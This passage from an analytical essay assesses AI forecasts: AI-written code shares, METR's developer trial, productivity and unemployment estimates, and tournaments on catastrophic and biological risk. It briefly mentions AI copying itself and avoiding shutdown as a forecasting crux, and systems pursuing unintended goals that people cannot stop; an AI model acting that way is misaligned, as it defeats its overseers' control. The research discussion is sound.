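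In September 2025 Amodei put the share at "70, 80, 90%". In a later interview he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams" when the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code. In January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a more clearly defined figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code. It considers 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Even so, eight months after the first deadline, the company could document more than 80% of merged code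 but not 90%.

Google was further behind. The AI-generated share of its code was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives around 30% for an earlier point in 2025, so Google was probably between 30% and 50% during Amodei's three-to-six-month window. *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) reported 75% in April 2026, counting code that AI generated and engineers approved. If adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, going from 75% to 90% takes about as long as going from 50% to 75%, so Google would reach 90% around October 2026, a year late.

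Figures for the whole industry are lower still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that by December 2024, three months before Amodei spoke, AI was writing 30% of the functions from contributors in the US and 12% of those from contributors in China.

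DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), a more recent industry survey covering more than 400 companies, reports that the share of AI-authored code rose from 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51.9% in the second. According to DX, the first-quarter figure was about five percentage points higher than in the previous report, which implies an earlier share of about 22%. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports on another survey, of 7,258 web developers, in which the average share rose from about 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026.

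A near-doubling in one quarter could partly reflect a change in how people answer. DX, which studies developers' productivity, warns that developers may overstate their AI use if they think managers reward it, and may leave out work that agents do alone. It interprets the answers as the share of work people hand to AI, not as a count of lines. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) warns that automatic detection will systematically undercount adoption if it relies on a single signal, such as configuration files. These errors could change the industry figure substantially and still leave it well below 90% in 2025.

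| Whose code | Figure nearest to September 2025 | Latest figure | 90% by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | – | Probably |
| Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate | Unclear |
| Anthropic, merged lines | About 50% | Over 80% (May 2026) | No |
| Google, new code | 50% | 75% (April 2026) | No |
| Companies in DX's surveys | About 22% | 51.9% (second quarter of 2026) | No |

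Amodei's prediction is best judged wrong, because he named no company and listeners reasonably took him to mean programmers in general. Redwood Research interpreted his words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42 (lower is better), while someone who gave the same event a 30% chance would have scored 0.09. His second prediction, about "essentially all" code, is harder to score because he said only that it "may" happen.

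In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei maintained that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". He said that writing 90% of the lines is far from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and further still from cutting the demand for engineers by 90%.

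He was right that the share of lines is a weak measure of productivity. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that a programmer who goes from no AI use to 30% makes only 2.4% more contributions. AI also tends to write longer code. If it does half the jobs but uses twice as many lines as a person for each, it will write two-thirds of the lines. DX found that the median proposed change to a company's code grew from 44 to 72 lines in a year. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

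### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR measured how AI affected developers' speed in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers, each with years of experience on a large open-source project, listed 246 real tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because the assignment was random, developers could not skew the average times by saving the easy tasks for AI.

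| Who made the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the trial | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The economists expected a task that took 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it. It took 119 minutes, almost twice their forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown would mean that every group had been far too optimistic.

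METR grouped its experts by field, as economists or machine learning experts, rather than by sector. Economists often work at universities, but machine learning experts work in both academia and industry, so the headline forecasts can't show which sector was more accurate. Despite the groups' very different training, their forecasts differed by one percentage point, and both missed the result by nearly 60 points.

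The developers worked more slowly with AI but still believed afterwards that it had made them faster, which suggests that surveys can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff may overstate them too. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, but Anthropic cited METR's research as a reason to think the true gain was lower.

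METR began a second round in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned, and with AI they now took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the 47 new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the new estimates are probably too low. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and decided to redesign the experiment.

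The original forecasts remain wrong, since they were about the tools of early 2025, but the 19% slowdown METR measured is no longer a good guide to what current tools do. It was also never a good guide to programmers in general, because METR deliberately chose developers who knew their code unusually well and had less to gain from help. Daniotti and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with AI finished tasks 26% faster.

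### Acemoglu's estimate and the OpenAI study behind it

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a much lower forecast than most. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years:

Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

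= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

This amounts to about 0.07 percentage points a year. The first number came from "GPTs are GPTs" (2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, the affiliated non-profit OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

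"GPTs are GPTs" set no date by which employers would use AI for these tasks, so nobody can score it as a forecast of adoption. People who quote it as a prediction that AI will take those jobs are misreading it. Acemoglu accepted OpenAI's view of what the models could do. He based his caution on the other two numbers, how many tasks would be worth automating and how much money that would save.

Aghion and Bunel started from the same OpenAI researchers' exposure estimates as Acemoglu but forecast that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues. That is 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. Academics therefore don't share a single forecast of AI's effect on productivity, and comparing Acemoglu with an AI company's chief executive greatly exaggerates the gap between academia and industry.

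Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034, but its first two numbers can already be compared with data. Together they imply that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks after ten years. LEAP's organisers estimate that generative AI already assists 4.1% of US work hours, though with wide uncertainty. Hours and tasks are different measures, but adoption seems to be well ahead of the pace he forecast.

The gain from each use is less certain. Daniotti and colleagues valued AI-assisted coding in the United States at $9.6–14.4 billion a year at late-2024 levels of use, or $64–96 billion if the larger effects from experiments are right. The ten-year gain that Acemoglu predicted would be worth about $190 billion in an economy of $29 trillion. Coding alone would have supplied 5–8% of that gain on the low estimate, and between a third and a half on the high one. METR's trial is a reason to doubt the high estimate,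 but AI's share of code has grown greatly since 2024.

Acemoglu's forecast was probably too low, but official productivity figures can't yet confirm or refute this. Measured productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, more than ten times the annual effect he predicted.

### Unemployment and agents in the workforce

In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push overall unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Because he said "could" and gave no probability, a rate of 5% in 2030 wouldn't strictly refute him.

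US unemployment was a little over 4% when Amodei spoke, so reaching 10%, the low end of his range, would take roughly ten million more unemployed people. Karger and colleagues' experts attributed about the same number of lost jobs to AI by 2050, and only if AI progresses rapidly. Amodei's low end would require a similar loss two decades sooner. The two measures differ, however, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

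So far the evidence concerns young workers more than the whole labour market. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment in this group 19% below that of their peers. The gap has widened, but the title indicates that there has been no economy-wide displacement of the kind Amodei described.

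AI may not have caused all of the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the firms that used it should have shown the largest declines. Davis (2026) found that employment in US sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Karger and colleagues review these studies and conclude that AI may already be affecting some groups, but that its overall effect is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

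In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The first prediction more or less came true in software, where agents were writing a large share of the code at some companies by the end of the year. There is much less evidence that agents materially changed what companies produced. Patel told Amodei in early 2026 that he had seen no renaissance of new software, despite all the projects people were starting with AI. Amodei partly agreed, saying that large firms need time for legal checks, security permissions and changes to old systems.

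Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He didn't say how much more slowly, so his remark shows only that he was too optimistic. It is still fairly good evidence, because the head of a company that spends heavily on AI has little to gain from admitting slow progress.

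### Economists and AI professionals compared

Karger and colleagues come closest to comparing the sectors on economic questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 research and engineering staff from AI companies and 25 people who work on AI policy. They pool the last two groups as "AI experts" in most of their results, so nearly half of the "AI experts" don't work in industry.

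Participants forecast average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods. They gave one forecast based on everything they expected and others that assumed particular scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
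| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The economists and AI experts made identical overall forecasts for this decade, so their scores will be identical too. They differ clearly only in their forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress. In that case, the AI experts expect the economy to grow by 29% over five years, while the economists expect 19%. Nobody will be able to score that difference if progress isn't rapid.

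Forecasters disagreed more within each group than between groups, as in LEAP. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Industry's private knowledge of the next model would therefore help little with such forecasts.

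The sample is a reason for caution because 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger's team contacted, or 3%, completed the survey. The team adjusted the economists' results for experience and region but considered the other groups too small for this. It also offered prizes for the best explanations, whereas LEAP rewards accuracy, and this difference may slightly affect the numbers people give.

### Revenue has grown faster than adoption

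AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and then to $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that this growth would slow somewhat in 2026, but annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to an August 2026 Reuters report citing one source. Tenfold annual growth would have brought it to only about $36 billion by then. The AI Digest's respondents had also forecast only about half of the industry's actual revenue for 2025.

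Anthropic's revenue grew almost sevenfold in seven months, while the share of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth in eight months. Most of the difference probably comes from existing customers using far more AI, though the company also sells abroad and may have taken customers from rivals. A programmer who used to ask a chatbot a few questions a day can now run agents for hours, but the Census Bureau counts the programmer's employer once in both cases. Forecasters who infer how widely AI has spread from revenue will therefore overestimate it, and revenue forecasts based on the number of firms using AI will be too low.

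Chief executives have mostly expected AI to change work sooner than it did. Amodei's prediction was too early about code, Zuckerberg's, by his own account, about agents, and Altman's, at least partly, about companies' output. But Amodei's guess about revenue was too low, so these executives don't overestimate everything they have an interest in promoting.

Academic forecasters have erred in both directions. The economists in METR's trial, who may not all have been academics, expected far too much from AI tools, while Acemoglu probably expected too little adoption. Ordinary industry researchers have hardly any record of forecasting deployment. "GPTs are GPTs" contains no dated forecast, and METR's headline results don't separate out the forecasts of machine learning experts who worked at companies. The 27 industry employees in Karger's survey did make dated forecasts, but none can be scored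 until the 2029 GDP figures are available.

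## Whether accurate forecasters hold different views of catastrophic risk

Nobody can yet score an estimate of catastrophic risk, but the people who make such estimates also forecast questions whose outcomes become known. If the most accurate of them tended to agree about the risk, their view would deserve extra weight. Two studies have compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of risk, and both found at most a slight connection. Neither separated industry researchers from academic ones, and no other study seems to have done so.

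### Accuracy and risk in the 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause were 6% and 1%. Who took part may explain some of the difference. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and readers of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

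Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared the median risk estimates in each. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The test had only 38 questions, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between skill and risk estimates. If the calculation included all 169 participants, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be significant. But luck affects everyone's score on so few questions, and this noise shrinks the observed correlation. Suppose skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.27 would then appear, on average, as 0.15, and the test would detect it only about half the time.

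The questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate technology, so a combined score could hide a link between accuracy on AI and worry about AI. Only four questions were about AI benchmarks, which is too few to test for that link on their own. A general expectation of rapid technological change could also explain both why the experts were more accurate on those questions and why they were more worried.

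Participants who best predicted what other participants would forecast gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The Institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability, since extinction questions take so long to resolve. However, people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, someone who gave a low estimate and assumed that everyone else agreed would score well without any special understanding of AI.

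Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's AI-risk forecasts. These proponents made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon, which could be true of sceptics too. A simpler explanation is that these proponents expect the danger to come from AI far more capable than anything they expect within a few years.

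The risk estimates are also imprecise, which would weaken any correlation with accuracy. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons too, so some of the disagreement about AI probably reflects a general tendency to give high or low numbers. In a survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An Institute employee commented that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but gave no measurement.

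Some forecasters with excellent records are more worried about catastrophic risk than the typical superforecaster. One reader of the announcement gave Samotsvety and Metaculus as examples, since both had done well in repeated forecasting contests run by Scott Alexander. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that ties between the forecasting communities could explain the similarity.

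### When worried and sceptical forecasters agree about the near term

According to the tournament's report, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so their scores on those are little help in judging who is right about 2100.

In a follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about the risk to find shorter-term questions whose answers would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

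Concerned and sceptical participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as a population that stays below one million for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' arguments may not have caused the fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public since GPT-4.

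The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their risk estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Progress in many other AI capabilities, the subject of most scored forecasts, did not seem to be a strong crux, and neither did AI's near-term economic effects.

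A made-up example helps to explain why the gap closes so little. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 40% chance of appearing by 2030. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 26% if it appears and 16% if it doesn't, so her current estimate is 20%. A sceptic gives the capability a 10% chance and would put the risk at 1% or 0.02%, so his current estimate is 0.12%. If the true chance of the capability is halfway between theirs, at 25%, the expected gap after 2030 is:

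0.25 × (26 − 1) + 0.75 × (16 − 0.02) ≈ 18.2 percentage points

The current gap is 19.9 points, so the answer would close about 8% of it on average. As long as the concerned forecaster's estimate stays above the sceptic's, the general formula is:

expected narrowing = ½ (p₁ − p₂)(m₁ + m₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two forecasters give the event, and m₁ and m₂ are how much higher each would put the risk if the event happened than if it didn't. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the expected narrowing is zero. Learning whether the event happened may still move the forecasters closer together or further apart, but these changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

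The groups also agreed about some distant events. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

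The 5% figure is also a prediction, based on what 22 people said in 2023 about how they would change their minds, and people may react quite differently when a dangerous capability appears. Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. The Institute left open how much the group that turns out to be right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

### A biological threshold that AI met years early

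Forecasts about biology are more concrete, because they cover both when AI would reach a capability and how much that would raise the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, first without assuming anything about AI and then under several assumptions about it.

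| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about problems in virology experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. Most forecasts of language model benchmarks erred in the same direction.

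It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%, because most respondents made that estimate while thinking that the threshold was years away. A model that met it by early 2026 would have suggested to them that AI in general was progressing startlingly fast. Once a model had met it, they could reasonably have decided that the test was easier, or less relevant to making a weapon, than they had thought.

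A later survey by the Institute is consistent with this. After o3 had met the threshold, the Institute asked 77 people how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents may have differed from those in the first study, assumed that safeguards would be in place, or not known about o3's result. But if they had accepted the first group's conditional estimate and known that models met the condition, they should have given a higher figure.

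### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, that tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Of the participants, all of whom had little laboratory experience, 76 had internet access only, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, they worked without technical instruction on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

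Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

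The participants had trouble turning information from the models into results. Models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

The trial shows that a model can pass the virology test without measurably improving what beginners achieve. It does not show that the risk stayed the same. So few people completed the sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It did not test experts, who could more easily recognise a bad answer. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone planning an attack would have to obtain, and it used models now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate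 of the worst case.

### How forecasters of the trial judged the risk

The 77 people in the later survey had also predicted the trial's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the groups' median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core sequence.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
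|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the samples were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, subject experts had been the more accurate group on AI benchmarks. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people on this question, after underestimating how well it would do on tests. Raising every AI forecast in response to the benchmark results would therefore have made predictions on this question worse.

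The survey also provided the second direct test of whether accurate forecasters hold different views on risk. Parry and colleagues ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% among all 77 respondents. The middle half of estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725% in the top group and from 0.005% to 1% in the full sample, so the difference between the medians is small compared with the disagreement within each group.

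The 12 questions all concerned a single trial, so they are closer to one test of judgement than to 12 separate ones. Ten of the 15 top forecasters were superforecasters, compared with 30 of the full 77, which might explain the top group's slightly lower estimate. That estimate is weak evidence that better forecasters see less risk, and it applies to one kind of outbreak in one year.

Estimates of the outbreak risk fell modestly after respondents learned the results. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again; 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By then respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

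They would also have raised their estimates if the trial had shown that language models help beginners. Asked to imagine a 2026 repeat in which 25% of people with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median respondent put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. These forecasters evidently think that laboratory skill matters, but that even a fivefold increase in beginners' success would only about double the risk. They expected 7% of the group with language models to succeed if the trial were actually repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

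### Evidence from longer forecasts

Before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term outcomes that reliably indicate long-term ones. The tournament's results are consistent with that warning, but its resolved questions covered outcomes less than three years ahead.

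Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose research introduced the idea of superforecasters, has studied much longer periods. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. On subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts, accuracy fell faster as the forecast period lengthened.

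This suggests that expertise can remain useful over decades, at least in some subjects. But forecasters of nuclear proliferation and border changes had past cases to learn from. There are none for human extinction caused by AI, so specialists' advantage on nuclear proliferation is a poor guide to whether AI specialists have an advantage in forecasting extinction.

When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, the Institute will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of long-term risk. It also plans to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

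LEAP, the Institute's expert panel, could test sooner whether accuracy is linked to risk estimates within each sector. It records respondents' jobs, its ninth survey covered catastrophic risk, and some of its capability questions resolve at the end of 2026. Industry and academic respondents had the same median estimate of extinction risk in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the link between accuracy and risk estimates could still differ between the two sectors. With 76 industry respondents, the correlation within industry would have to be about 0.32 for an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a difference between industry and an equally large academic group, their correlations would have to differ by about 0.45.

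## How far a capability record can inform a risk estimate

People often cite someone's success in predicting AI capabilities as a reason to trust their estimate of catastrophic risk. The argument holds only if that success came from understanding AI, and the same understanding helps to predict what happens once AI is far more capable. The two studies that compared accuracy with risk estimates found at most a slight link, but they were too small to settle the matter.

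A good record can also come from luck, or from a habit of expecting fast change. Someone with that habit would have done well on language model benchmarks after 2021 and badly on carbon capture. Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 are better evidence of understanding, because he listed in advance most of the improvements that later raised the scores. But he was using knowledge of models and training data to predict test results. A risk estimate also depends on whether a very capable system would pursue goals its developers didn't intend and whether people could stop it, neither of which affected the MATH scores.

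### Arrival and conditional risk

An estimate of catastrophic risk by some date has two main parts:

risk = chance that a dangerous capability arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

The conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe if the capability arrives. The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI, which would need a separate term.

A record on capability questions tests only forecasts of whether a capability will arrive, while a risk estimate also depends on the chance of harm if it does. Suppose a reader gives a capability a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 5% chance of causing harm if it arrives. Impressed by the record of people who expect fast progress, the reader raises the chance of arrival to 80%. The overall risk rises from 1.5% to 4%. Disagreement about the chance of harm after arrival can change the estimate far more.

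| Chance of arrival | Conditional risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% |

If two forecasters expect the same capabilities, but one puts the risk given their arrival at 20% and the other at 0.5%, the first forecaster's overall risk estimate is 40 times as high. A forecaster who starts with a 30% chance of arrival can raise their overall estimate at most 3.3-fold by revising that chance, because no probability exceeds 100%.

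In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the sceptical and concerned participants gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100 (90% and 88%), but their estimates of existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. Dividing each group's catastrophe estimate by its arrival estimate gives the risk of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, a difference of a factor of about 170. This is approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Since the two groups agree so closely about arrival, checking those forecasts against the outcome can't show which group to trust about catastrophe.

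The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed partly about how long the harm would take. For the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. A record of predicting slow change over many decades might therefore help to choose between the two groups' forecasts, but no one has such a record for AI.

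The date of arrival can also affect the conditional risk. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2050, researchers and governments have twenty fewer years to prepare. Someone who thinks those years would halve the conditional risk should assign twice as much risk to a 2030 arrival as to a 2050 one. A good capability forecaster can help estimate the date, but benchmark results don't show how much the extra years would reduce the risk.

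The conditional risk also depends on how people respond to the danger. A reader of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared this with an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but someone still has to deflect it. Two forecasters can therefore agree about how dangerous a system is and give very different risk estimates because one expects a better response.

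Uncertainty about the conditional risk makes a single number hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives the capability an 80% chance and thinks the conditional risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 20%. The ordinary average is 10.25%, which gives an overall risk of 8.2%. The geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is about 3.2%, for an overall risk of 2.5%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry by Bates, argued that averages mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. It gave a best estimate of about 1.6% but preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. Proper scoring rules reward reporting the ordinary average, so a forecaster who thinks the risk is probably tiny can still be right to report a much higher figure.

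### How slowly low probabilities can be scored

Suppose two forecasters gave 3% and 0.38%, the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, to each of a long series of independent events that really happen 3% of the time. Each event that happens favours the 3% forecaster by 7.9 to 1. Each one that doesn't favours the 0.38% forecaster by 1.027 to 1. On average, each question adds this much to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the 3% forecaster:

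0.03 × ln(0.03 / 0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.9962) ≈ 0.036

Odds of 20 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 83 resolved questions on average. Even after 83 questions, there is a 28% chance that no more than one event has happened, in which case the results would favour the wrong forecaster. If the true rate were 0.38%, it would take about 160 questions to favour the 0.38% forecaster by 20 to 1.

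No comparable series of resolved forecasts exists for AI catastrophes, and a single question shows very little about forecasters' accuracy. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. That outcome was only 1.04 times as likely under their forecast as under a forecast of 5%.

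Extinction forecasts are even harder to evaluate, because people can score them only if extinction has not happened. The lower forecast will therefore always score better, whatever the real risk was.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment to argue that scoring can't detect people who overestimate rare events. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and states it. Another does the same, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each forecaster would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would have the better logarithmic score, or around a trillion with the Brier score.

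These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a paired comparison using the logarithmic score would need about 110,000 questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. The comparison is therefore more feasible than the essay suggests, but the 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions on all subjects.

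Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for extinction forecasts, partly because forecasters can now use the tournament's published medians as an obvious target, so later forecasts could converge on them without any new evidence.

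### Arguments about whether a record transfers

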